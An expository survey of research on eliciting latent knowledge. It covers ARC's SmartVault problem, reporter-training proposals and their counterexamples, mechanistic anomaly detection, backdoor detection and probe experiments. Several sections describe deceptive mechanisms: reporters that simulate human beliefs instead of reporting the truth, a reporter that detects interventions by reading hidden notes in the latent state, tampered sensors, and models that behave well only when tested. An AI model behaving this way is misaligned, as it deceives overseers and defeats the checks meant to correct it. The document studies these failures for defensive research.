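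As with the fake picture whose edge is visible in only one of two videos, the human simulator's answer changes abruptly between the last two attempts, while the direct translator's answer hardly changes. Such jumps can occur because the simulator reasons backwards from observations to the world. Similarly, a runner's position on a circular 400-meter track changes smoothly with the distance covered, but the distance in the current lap, when inferred from the position, jumps from almost 400 meters to zero at the starting line.

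Developers could look for pairs of inputs with nearly identical latent states and penalize a reporter whose answers for the two inputs differ a lot. They could apply this test only to questions whose answers should change smoothly with the world, such as where an object is.

This fails if small differences between latent states can represent large differences in the world. For example, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where a small edit such as inserting "not" greatly changes the meaning. The honest reporter's answers would then jump, while a simulator's might change more smoothly.

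Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might not help, because the world itself has abrupt changes. A ball rolling slightly too slowly to clear a ridge comes back down, while a slightly faster one ends up on the other side. An honest reporter has to give very different answers about where the two balls are a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity under which the direct translator would always do better than the simulator.

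### Giving the reporter less to read

Like the penalty on late-computed variables, several contest entries tried to exploit the fact that only a simulator needs the observations. They limited what the reporter can read. One version trains another network, the reconstructor, to recover the video from the activations the reporter uses, and penalizes the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds.

If the reporter can choose which activations to use for each input, it may need fewer of them to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true, which is the problem described earlier. The reconstructor doesn't solve this, since the activations that reveal people's beliefs may reveal less of the video than those that reveal the truth.

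Developers could instead give the reporter a fixed set of activations for each question. This would work if the predictor always stored facts about the diamond in the same activations. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language and add each new one wherever there was space. The claim about the diamond's location could then be stored in different activations for each input, and a translator restricted to a fixed set would often miss it.

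Another possibility is to train many reporters on random sets of activations and hope that some sets allow translation but not simulation. This would fail if any 1,000 of a million activations were enough to simulate a person but translation required 500,000, because every set large enough for translation would also be large enough for simulation. Hiding random parts of the input has a similar weakness, because a simulator can still work out its best answer from what remains.

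A more flexible approach is to have a network, called the compressor, turn the latent state into a short summary, Z, before the reporter sees it. Training rewards the compressor when a reporter can use Z to answer a large set of questions, S, and penalizes it when Z is long or lets a reconstructor recover the video. Without the video, the reporter can't simulate a person watching it.

The compressor does have it, though, and could carry out the simulation itself, working out what people would believe about the questions in S and writing a summary of those beliefs. If S contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the answers fit into 1,000 bits, or fewer if some answers make others likely. This is much shorter than a summary that retains the activations a translator would read. It contains nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply, and it reproduces every human mistake.

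Finding the shortest summary may take too much computation. The obvious method tries every combination of answers, and 1,000 questions have 2^1,000 combinations. ARC acknowledged that compression does seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. It described it as a further pessimistic assumption that some method can get close to the best summary with little computation. ARC expected that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

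### Changing the predictor through the reporter

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski proposed testing whether the reporter's answers respond correctly to interventions. A person picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's. Developers find the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter give that answer, recompute everything that depends on the changed part, and ask further questions. The reporter gets no information about whether or how they intervened. The person then judges whether its new answers are plausible.

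For example, suppose people think that a break-in happens on one night in a hundred, and that the alarm rings in 90% of break-ins and on 1% of other nights. Someone asks what would have happened if the alarm had rung. To make a direct translator report this, developers change the predictor's variable for the alarm. A break-in comes before the alarm in the chain of causes, so its probability stays at 1%.

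A simulator relies on the recording, so the smallest change that affects its answer puts the sound of an alarm into the recording. The observer it simulates doesn't know that anybody interfered, and infers

P(break-in | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

The person who requested the change knows that making an alarm ring doesn't cause a burglary, and can reject the answer. They have this advantage even if they don't understand the predictor, because they made up the scenario. People can be wrong about causes, so Demski suggested averaging the penalty over all the causal models they consider possible.

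The test depends on finding the right change. If facts have no fixed place in the predictor, as with the list of claims, there may be no well-defined set of activations to alter.

The test also fails against a reporter that can detect the intervention. Suppose the reporter checks a small part of the latent state, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "the alarm rang because somebody made it ring", and simulates a person who knows this. It then gives a 1% chance of a break-in, as the honest reporter does.

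Writing this note may require changing only a few activations, far fewer than a realistic change to the predictor's representation of the vault would. So the search for the smallest change selects the note. Demski found a similar counterexample and observed that the reporter would look suspicious because it would always read its notes from the same place.

We might be able to penalize this, but a reporter could also spread its notes over the whole latent state. Adding noise after the intervention might erase the notes, unless the reporter repeats each one in many places. But the noise could also alter the facts that an honest reporter reads. Using one reporter to make the change and another to answer the questions might not help either, because both could learn the same code.

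The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath didn't find much of the later work on solving ELK useful, and thought it often reinvented existing methods, including causal interchange interventions. In these, researchers copy activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another, then check whether the output changes as it should if those activations represent a particular fact. The researchers usually already know that fact for both inputs. Demski's proposal tries to avoid needing this knowledge by letting the person invent the change. As a result, it needs the reporter to find the relevant activations and gives the reporter the chance to leave notes.

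### Using the human's model to save work

Another proposal would make honest translation save the predictor some computation. The predictor processes an input part of the way, and the reporter translates the resulting state into a state of the human's model. A separate AI that is very good at reasoning within that model works out what follows from the translated state. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish its forecast.

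The other AI can work out where the diamond will probably go next if the reporter tells it that the diamond is in a thief's bag. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because the predictor would already have had to do all the reasoning needed to describe what a person would believe.

However, the predictor could use the other AI for its own calculations. If it needs the result of a computation C, the reporter can describe an imaginary room where a computer is running C and everything that happens next depends on the output. The other AI then has to run C to say what happens. This is much like the useless translation in the Game of Life that described the world as a computer inside the human's model. If the other AI spent nearly all its time on C, the predictor would be making close to the best possible use of it, even though the imaginary room has almost nothing to do with the vault.

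### Small steps from a simple predictor

It may be easier to keep a reporter honest than to make it honest in the first place. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation might be the shortest or fastest way to answer questions. Developers could therefore train a series of gradually stronger predictors, M₁ to M_N, with a reporter for each, R₁ to R_N. They would penalize the complexity of each change from one reporter to the next, instead of the complexity of the final reporter.

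Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first translator is 1,000 bits long, that each new predictor requires 200 more bits of translation, and that a human simulator takes 4,000 bits. After 50 steps, the translator is 11,000 bits long, so an ordinary length penalty would favor the simulator. But at every step, updating the translator takes only 200 bits, while switching to the simulator takes 4,000. ARC compares this with the optimistic view, common among machine learning researchers, that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because that requires only small updates.

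The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor can track gliders and other objects or update individual cells, and there may be no obvious method in between. The predictor can still change gradually, for example by first giving the new method 1% of the weight in its forecasts and then slowly increasing that share.

The translator can't grow gradually in the same way, because it needs a complete translation of the new method even while that method has little weight. If that translation takes 50,000 bits and simulating a person for the new method takes 4,000, adding the simulator is the smaller change. The result is a mixed reporter that translates knowledge stored in the old form and simulates a person for knowledge stored in the new one.

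A predictor that used both methods might learn to convert between them, for example by tracking most of the grid as gliders and switching to cells in important regions. The reporter could then reuse that conversion. ARC replied that in the hard case a translation is more complex than either method of prediction. The predictor might therefore forecast better if the bits needed for a translation went into improving the new method until the old one was unnecessary. Whether real predictors switch methods this abruptly remains an empirical question.

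Other contestants proposed improving the labels in small steps. Let H(n) be the answers of an evaluator who becomes more careful as n increases and is eventually always right. Training on H(1) to H(N) might teach the reporter to answer truthfully, but it might also teach it to simulate H(M) for some M greater than N. If the evaluator at level M misses a kind of tampering, so does the reporter. Labeling each answer with its n forces the reporter to learn how answers change with care, but it may then model how the developers produced the data. If it is asked for an answer at an n far larger than any in the data, it could treat the number as a mistake.

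Developers might also train reporters in simulated worlds, where they know the truth. The simulations would have to resemble the real world very closely, or predictors trained in them would be less competitive and the reporter's honesty might not carry over to the real world. A learned simulator could be realistic enough, but developers would then need to solve ELK for that simulator in order to find out what was happening inside it.

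### Extending a safe reporter without limit

In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint and colleagues (2022) ask what would follow if a method were guaranteed to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. They consider a yes-or-no question, a set C of cases in which it has a definite answer, and a smaller easy set E that people can label without error. Given these labels and a suitable predictor, the method must find a reporter that is safe, meaning it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that generalizes, meaning it answers "yes" in at least one case outside E. The reporter may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".

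A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its execution trace already meets both requirements. Flint and colleagues leave "simple" undefined because their argument doesn't depend on how it is defined.

The argument is that such a method could extend its own training data. Whenever a safe reporter answers "yes" outside E, the answer is correct, so developers can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor, and apply the method again. They keep the earlier reporters and accept a "yes" from any of them, which remains safe because none gives a false "yes". If developers can find a suitable predictor for every easy set short of C, the process can stop only when it has covered all of C. Flint and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the process will ever cover all of C.

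They doubt that such a reporter could exist. People adjust their concepts when they meet unfamiliar situations, and the adjustment depends on what they want. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local license. The organizers could have extended the distinction in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that extended human concepts correctly in every case would need a lot of information about human values, but its training data contained only plain facts.

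Limiting the reporter to familiar situations may not avoid the problem, because the reporter would still have to recognize where a concept stops applying. Flint and colleagues illustrate this with surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. Flint and colleagues suspect that no method can meet both requirements using only a finite set of easy cases, but they have not formally proved it.

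One of several objections from readers of the proposal showed that a method can keep making progress forever and still solve very few cases. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and each round of the method removes one more space from the end of an essay before trying to classify it. Every round handles some new essays, but the method only ever produces a classifier that ignores spaces at the end. Flint and colleagues agreed that the argument might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. At 10% per round, only about 0.5% of them would be left after 50 rounds. But a solution to ELK doesn't have to meet that requirement.

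Small errors would also accumulate. If each new label has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that 500 of them are all correct is about 0.7%. Flint and colleagues suggested combining reporters that rely on different sensors, but a reader replied that such reporters could still make the same mistakes.

Others objected that repeated rounds can't create information that the original data lacked. Flint and colleagues agreed, but replied that the rounds might only be slowly working out what the data already implies. They wanted to find out how much the easy cases imply about the hard ones.

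A more direct objection is that two worlds could give the method exactly the same labels and other information but have different right answers in some hard case, so a safe method would have to answer "no" in both. Flint and colleagues replied that this reasoning would also prove ordinary learning from examples impossible. But ordinary learning comes with no guarantee against a false "yes", so the objection still seems to hold against the safety requirement. Assuming that a suitable predictor exists doesn't remove the difficulty, because we could know that some simple function of the trace gives safe answers without knowing which one.

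The argument about values may also require more of the reporter than ARC does. Flint and colleagues define C to include only cases with a definite answer, yet their puzzle involves cases in which people would have to revise their concepts. Narrow elicitation leaves those cases out, and the reporter could call them ambiguous. A planner that looks for plans with a clear "yes" could then avoid them without anyone settling the right answer. But the reporter would still have to recognize them, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image biology would have labeled the dog healthy without hesitation.

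## Asking why the answers hold: explanations of a model's behaviour

The direct translator and the human simulator can both give consistent answers, so it may help to examine the reasons for their consistency. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach to ELK than any other, although they couldn't yet define what counts as a reason.

### Training a reporter together with a reason

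We can think of a reason as a way to verify that a reporter's answers will probably be consistent. The crudest way is to run the predictor and the reporter on many inputs and compare the answers, but there may be a shorter way. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. Suppose one neuron represents the diamond's presence at the first time, another represents its presence at the second, and a large weight connects them. Someone could then see from that weight why the two answers agree, without running the whole model.

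Training would then search for both a reporter and a reason why its answers are consistent, and the penalty could depend on that reason. Preferring short reasons might favor the translator, whose answers are consistent because of local facts like that weight. The simulator might need a longer reason, which would have to explain why the predicted observations fit together and why the simulator's inferences from them do too. Developers might also prefer reasons that depend more on the predictor than on the reporter, but nobody has defined that difference.

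A more philosophical suggestion is to treat consistency as evidence that a reporter is correct, meaning that it matches the parts of the predictor's model and the human's model that describe the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random reporter in 10^12 is correct, and that a reason based on the predictor's own connections is 10^15 times as likely to turn up if the reporter is correct. The odds that it is correct are then about 1,000 to 1. But a reporter that searches for coherent stories will find them whether or not it is correct, so its consistency is hardly evidence and the odds stay at about one in 10^12.

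### Why the sensors agree

By late 2022, the programme no longer needed a reporter. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) examines why the predicted sensor readings agree with one another, and whether they agree for the usual reason on a new input.

Developers start with trusted data, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's forecasts for these cases share a specific pattern in which several cameras show the same diamond from matching angles, and it barely changes over time. Developers look for an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern from these inputs. When a new plan leads to a reassuring forecast, they check whether π still explains the forecast and reject the plan if it doesn't.

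For instance, π might be that the picture is stable because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture is just as stable, but π no longer applies because the atoms have changed. π would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom copy. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, and the swap was a very large disturbance.

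This method tests whether the predictor handled an input by its usual mechanism, regardless of how unusual the input looks. It is attractive for the hard case of ELK because nobody has to find the correspondence c. People supply the trusted data and define a reassuring reading, and a program applies π, which may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. However, they learn only whether the usual mechanism was at work, so they can't use the method to find out where the diamond went.

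### Presuming independence

ARC wants to explain a model's behaviour with heuristic arguments, which are estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone points out structure that connects them. These are weaker than proofs, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a network that simulates physics will keep diamonds in place. In an interview with Filan, Mark Xu discussed ARC's attempt to make such reasoning mathematically precise, in the hope that it would also give a definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

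Here is a small example with invented numbers. The diamond stays in the vault in 90% of runs. A camera and a pressure plate each give a reassuring reading in 99% of those runs and in 1% of the others, so each is reassuring in

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%

of all runs. Someone who knows only this figure presumes independence and estimates that both sensors are reassuring in 0.892² ≈ 79.6% of runs. The predictor's forecasts show 88.2%. An argument that both sensors respond to the diamond gives

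0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 88.2%

and so accounts for the whole gap. It still presumes independence, but only between the two sensors' errors once we know whether the diamond is there. If somebody later pointed out that the sensors share a power supply, the estimate would change again. A valid proof can't be overturned like this.

ARC worked through a similar case in the Game of Life. Two sensors, A and B, each report whether a single cell is alive. They are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, a distance a glider covers in 100 steps. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The observed rate is 0.01%, a hundred times as high.

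The generative model in the example fills a grid with cells that each have a 10% chance of being alive, then applies the rules. If we assume that all cells are independent at each step, we estimate that 4.8% are alive after one step and 0.7% after two. The first figure is correct because the starting cells are independent, but the second is too low because the live cells are by then clustered and help keep one another alive. Under this assumption, we also treat A and B as independent. Accounting for the fact that a glider sometimes appears at A and reaches B without hitting anything raises the estimate for the A-B pattern to about 0.004%, which is forty times the original estimate but still less than half the true rate.

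A program can use the same argument to classify individual cases. It checks whether the glider's five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way. If they appeared and their path was clear, a glider caused the pattern. The program can establish this even if the scientists don't know what a glider looks like.

### Deciding which reasons count as normal

A real explanation would contain many reasons. Tampering may be one of them, because the predictor may give it some probability even on trusted data. The table shows made-up shares for a predictor that forecasts a reassuring picture.

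| Reason for the reassuring picture | Share on trusted data |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 97% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 2.95% |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.04% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.01% |

The developers see the four reasons without these labels and know only that tampering accounts for at most 0.1% of the total. ARC would therefore call any set of reasons plausibly good if it accounts for at least 99.9%, and reject a plan if some plausibly good set fails to cover it. Every such set includes the first two reasons but may omit the other two, so the method correctly rejects tampering but also rejects the guard. Lowering the limit to 0.02% would make the method accept the guard, if the developers could be that sure of their data. With a billion equally common reasons and a limit of one in a billion, the method would reject everything.

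The method also fails if an argument can be divided arbitrarily. Every new input has some property X that is rare in the trusted data. Someone could split the glider argument into "gliders when X is true" and "gliders when X is false". The second part explains nearly all the trusted data but not the new input, so every new input would look anomalous. ARC hopes that a good definition of heuristic arguments will exclude such divisions.

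False alarms become more serious when a good plan does something new. If nobody attempted a theft in the trusted data, a clever defense is as unfamiliar as tampering. ARC's tentative solution uses two sensors to locate the diamond in the chain of causes. Developers look for an explanation that meets three conditions:

- It accounts for nearly all of the correlation between the camera and the pressure plate on the trusted data.
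- It accounts for the camera's reading on the new input.
- It accounts for the plate's reading on the new input.

ARC then asks whether such an explanation can leave the two readings' agreement on the new input unexplained. After a real defense, it can't, because both readings depend on the diamond being safe, and the same link from the diamond to the sensors explains the correlation in the trusted data. After tampering, the explanation can trace each reading separately to the robber without explaining why the two agree. This test would let a new defense pass while still exposing the tampering. But it requires defining a "correlation" on a single input, and ARC set the idea aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

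David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that any method could draw this line. In one example from *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), his series of posts about the programme's difficulties, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but because of physics that appears nowhere in the trusted data. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a thief merely brings a different kind of drill, although others at ARC thought a false alarm would take something more outlandish.

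ARC later proposed using the fragility of tampering to detect it. If developers delete half the actions from an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will all show that it's gone. If they delete half the actions from a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. So a plan is suspicious if carrying out only part of it makes the cameras contradict each other.

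Matolcsi thinks this could be useful but sees several problems. The number of possible parts grows exponentially with the length of the plan, though a good search might help. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, and then deleting the hiring leaves no half-finished tampering. If the thief is the one attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest defense leaves some cameras exposed, so the honest plan produces contradictory pictures too. ARC had no answer to this last case. Matolcsi also couldn't see why the proposal needed heuristic arguments, since one can delete parts of a plan without explaining anything.

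### Mechanisms that no feasible test can separate

Even with a perfect definition of "the usual reason", developers need a program that can recognize it in a reasonable time. The primality tests described earlier show how this could fail. A number n passes the Fermat test for every choice of a when no prime divides n twice and, for each prime p that divides n,

p − 1 divides n − 1

If n is prime, the only such p is n itself, so the condition holds trivially. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, the numbers 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. So 561 passes as a prime would, but through a series of coincidences rather than because it is prime. Nearly all random numbers that pass are prime, so someone who had explained why they pass would want to recognize 561 as an anomaly.

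Better tests can do this, but there is no obvious way to derive one automatically. The Alignment Research Center would be reassured by a method that builds a better test from the Fermat test plus a short piece of advice, such as "randomize these parts". If the advice took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the advice might be no harder than finding the test. But the method would have to work without using any facts about numbers.

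The Alignment Research Center's main hope at the time was that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. It gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, that would also be a problem for interpretability, because even a thorough understanding of a network would not provide a fast test where none exists.

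The remaining options would use some other feature of tampering. Developers could make the sensors so robust that deceiving them is harder than protecting the diamond. Or they could make the sensors robust enough that no plan deceives them by accident, and then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the system that proposes plans. That system might have to represent a difference that the predictor ignores. It might also propose successful plans without representing which mechanism makes them succeed, but the primality example doesn't easily extend to this case.

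### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The programme also assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

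A reversible circuit is one whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output, so the whole circuit just rearranges the possible strings of bits. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V which takes C and a string of advice, π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

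- For every C with property P(C), some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros (2^20). If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of their outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros as well, and we would expect 1,024 such cases. The chance of none at all is about

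(1 − 2^−10)^(2^20) ≈ e^−1024 ≈ 10^−445

A circuit with this property therefore seems to need a special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns every final zero into a one. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, the reason can be written as a short π.

ARC first considered the property of outputting 1 on every input, but V could then try a few random inputs and accept if they all gave 1, without using an explanation. The final version uses a property whose violations may be too rare for sampling to find.

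V doesn't have to be right about every circuit. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that every unsolvable logic puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable. The 99% requirement allows V to rely on heuristic evidence. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. About 37% of such circuits (1/e) would have the property by chance. V has to accept those, and since there may be no other difference between them and the rest, it would probably accept the rest as well.

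*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brings the question closer to machine learning by studying networks with random weights. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself if a plausible extra assumption holds.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is not enough for ELK. It guarantees that a suitable π exists but not that anyone could find it. V also checks only a property of a whole circuit, while ELK requires identifying which mechanism was at work on a particular input. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs and change direction.

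### Backdoors as a test case

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. ARC proposed backdoor detection as a test of its methods because researchers know that the backdoor and the network's normal behavior come from different mechanisms. An attacker trains a network to do a task normally on clean data and to produce a large output when the trigger is present. The defender, who has the network and the clean data, sees a new input that produces a large output and must decide whether the backdoor caused it. In the hardest version, the defender chooses a method first and the attacker then designs a backdoor to defeat it.

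Detecting a backdoor during an attack is much easier than finding it before anyone uses it. Suppose an attacker adds a check to the network for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Someone who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so ordinary testing would never reveal it. But if the check is plainly visible in the network, a defender who examines the activations during an attack sees the check succeed for the first time.

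ARC studied backdoors mathematically in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In a simple case, a defender can detect an attack without understanding the network, by learning a copy of its normal behavior. Suppose the trigger is present in one input in a million, and 1,000 random examples are enough to learn a copy that is right on 99% of inputs. The chance that any of those examples contains the trigger is only 0.1%, so the copy almost certainly lacks the backdoor. If the attacked input is itself random, the copy gives the normal answer with a probability of about 99%, and its disagreement with the network exposes the attack.

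This argument doesn't apply to the SmartVault, because the planner searches for plans with reassuring forecasts instead of choosing plans at random. It may therefore find exactly the plans where the copy is wrong. A powerful predictor's behavior may also be too complicated to relearn from a modest number of examples.

The defender then has to look inside the network, which the attacker can obfuscate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is the kind of scrambling that also threatened tests for human simulators. If an adversary could scramble a network's weights this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as gradient descent adds it. This could help a developer who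 controls the training, but not someone who receives a finished network from an attacker.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, also tested anomaly detection, using language models with deliberately planted quirks. The detectors learned what a model's internal features normally look like in a training environment, then had to flag cases from a test environment that differed substantially. The researchers tried many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was reliable on all of them. The researchers think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detection and evaluation. These detectors measure how unusual the features are without explaining why the model gave its answer, so the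 results don't show whether heuristic arguments would do better.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to detect the catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three events can estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results to get 10^−18, using about three million runs in total.

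The estimates have to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose its argument implies an average output of 0 over 2^n inputs, but it runs 100 of them and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n until the estimator has an argument that connects the tested inputs to the rest. This restriction would be useful against a network that behaves well only during testing.

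The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such estimators exist. For every network there should be an explanation π, of a length at most proportional to the number of parameters, that lets an estimator achieve

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy of sampling with the same number of runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, both methods get 10,000 runs and a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. The average is over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because π could otherwise just contain the answer to a single question.

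A stronger version requires that an algorithm running alongside training can find π in time proportional to the training time. If finding π took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. This requirement is much looser than the competitiveness requirement in the original ELK problem.

ARC has made the most progress so far on random problems. It has an algorithm that beats sampling on multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on it. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes more general methods that also cover random logic problems. But a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain. For two-layer networks with a trained second layer, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025. In its 2026 account, ARC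 concedes that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it has to identify structure and use it to improve an estimate.

### What an explanation may take for granted

A network trained on real data also reflects facts that no analysis of its weights could derive, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation has to take some of these facts as given. Matolcsi asked what would then stop it from also assuming that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. An explanation that assumed this could miss that the model was only pretending.

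Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. It would take as given only facts about the outside world that it learns from data, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This boundary is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but Christiano acknowledged that it makes the first part of the plan more ambitious. ARC hasn't yet tested whether its methods can separate the two kinds of fact in a trained network.

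In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could find both. He gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%, and thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

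Those goals concern predicting how a model will behave, which is only part of the SmartVault problem. An estimator could correctly predict that the cameras will show a diamond without revealing whether there will be one. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to help tell these cases apart, but according to the 2026 account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some at ARC remain optimistic about it, but it is "mostly on the back burner" while they work on explaining why models achieve a low loss at all.

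## Experiments with probes: from easy questions to hard ones

The simplest reporter that researchers have tested on real language models is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many statements, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict from them whether each statement is true. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability.

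Such a probe is tiny compared with the reporters that ARC has in mind. The language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 7.8 billion parameters and 4,096 activations at each position in a layer. A linear probe for it needs 4,096 weights, about one for every two million parameters in the model. If the probe works, the model has already done nearly all the computation needed to translate its internal state into a true answer. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may not contain the answer, it may store the answer in a form that takes more computation to read, or training may have fitted the probe to some other feature that matches the examples.

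### Answers that agree with their negations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels, so the probe can't copy human mistakes from them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and did the same for the "no" activations, so that the probe couldn't just detect the last word.

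The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes it unless at least one probability is close to zero. For example, with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 here.

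Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those datasets, average accuracy was 71.2% for CCS, 67.2% for asking the models directly with a correction for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but when UnifiedQA was asked directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The CCS probe on the same model was 82.1% accurate before the change and 83.8% after.

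This is encouraging for ELK because the probe recovered answers that the model's output got wrong. But Burns and colleagues' method assumes that readout takes little computation, since it requires activations from which a small probe could learn the answers if given correct labels.

### Features other than truth

CCS relies on the idea that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can do so. Let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs h for the "yes" text and 1 − h for the "no" text has a loss of

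[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss therefore can't single out truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such feature or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In another, the prompt described only Alice's general views. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them learned Alice's opinion on the relevant questions while the rest did not.

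A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a simple human simulator, and it can pass the consistency check. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the truth was still visible, but the added feature was more prominent. So a reporter can give a person's opinion instead of the truth even if translation takes hardly any computation.

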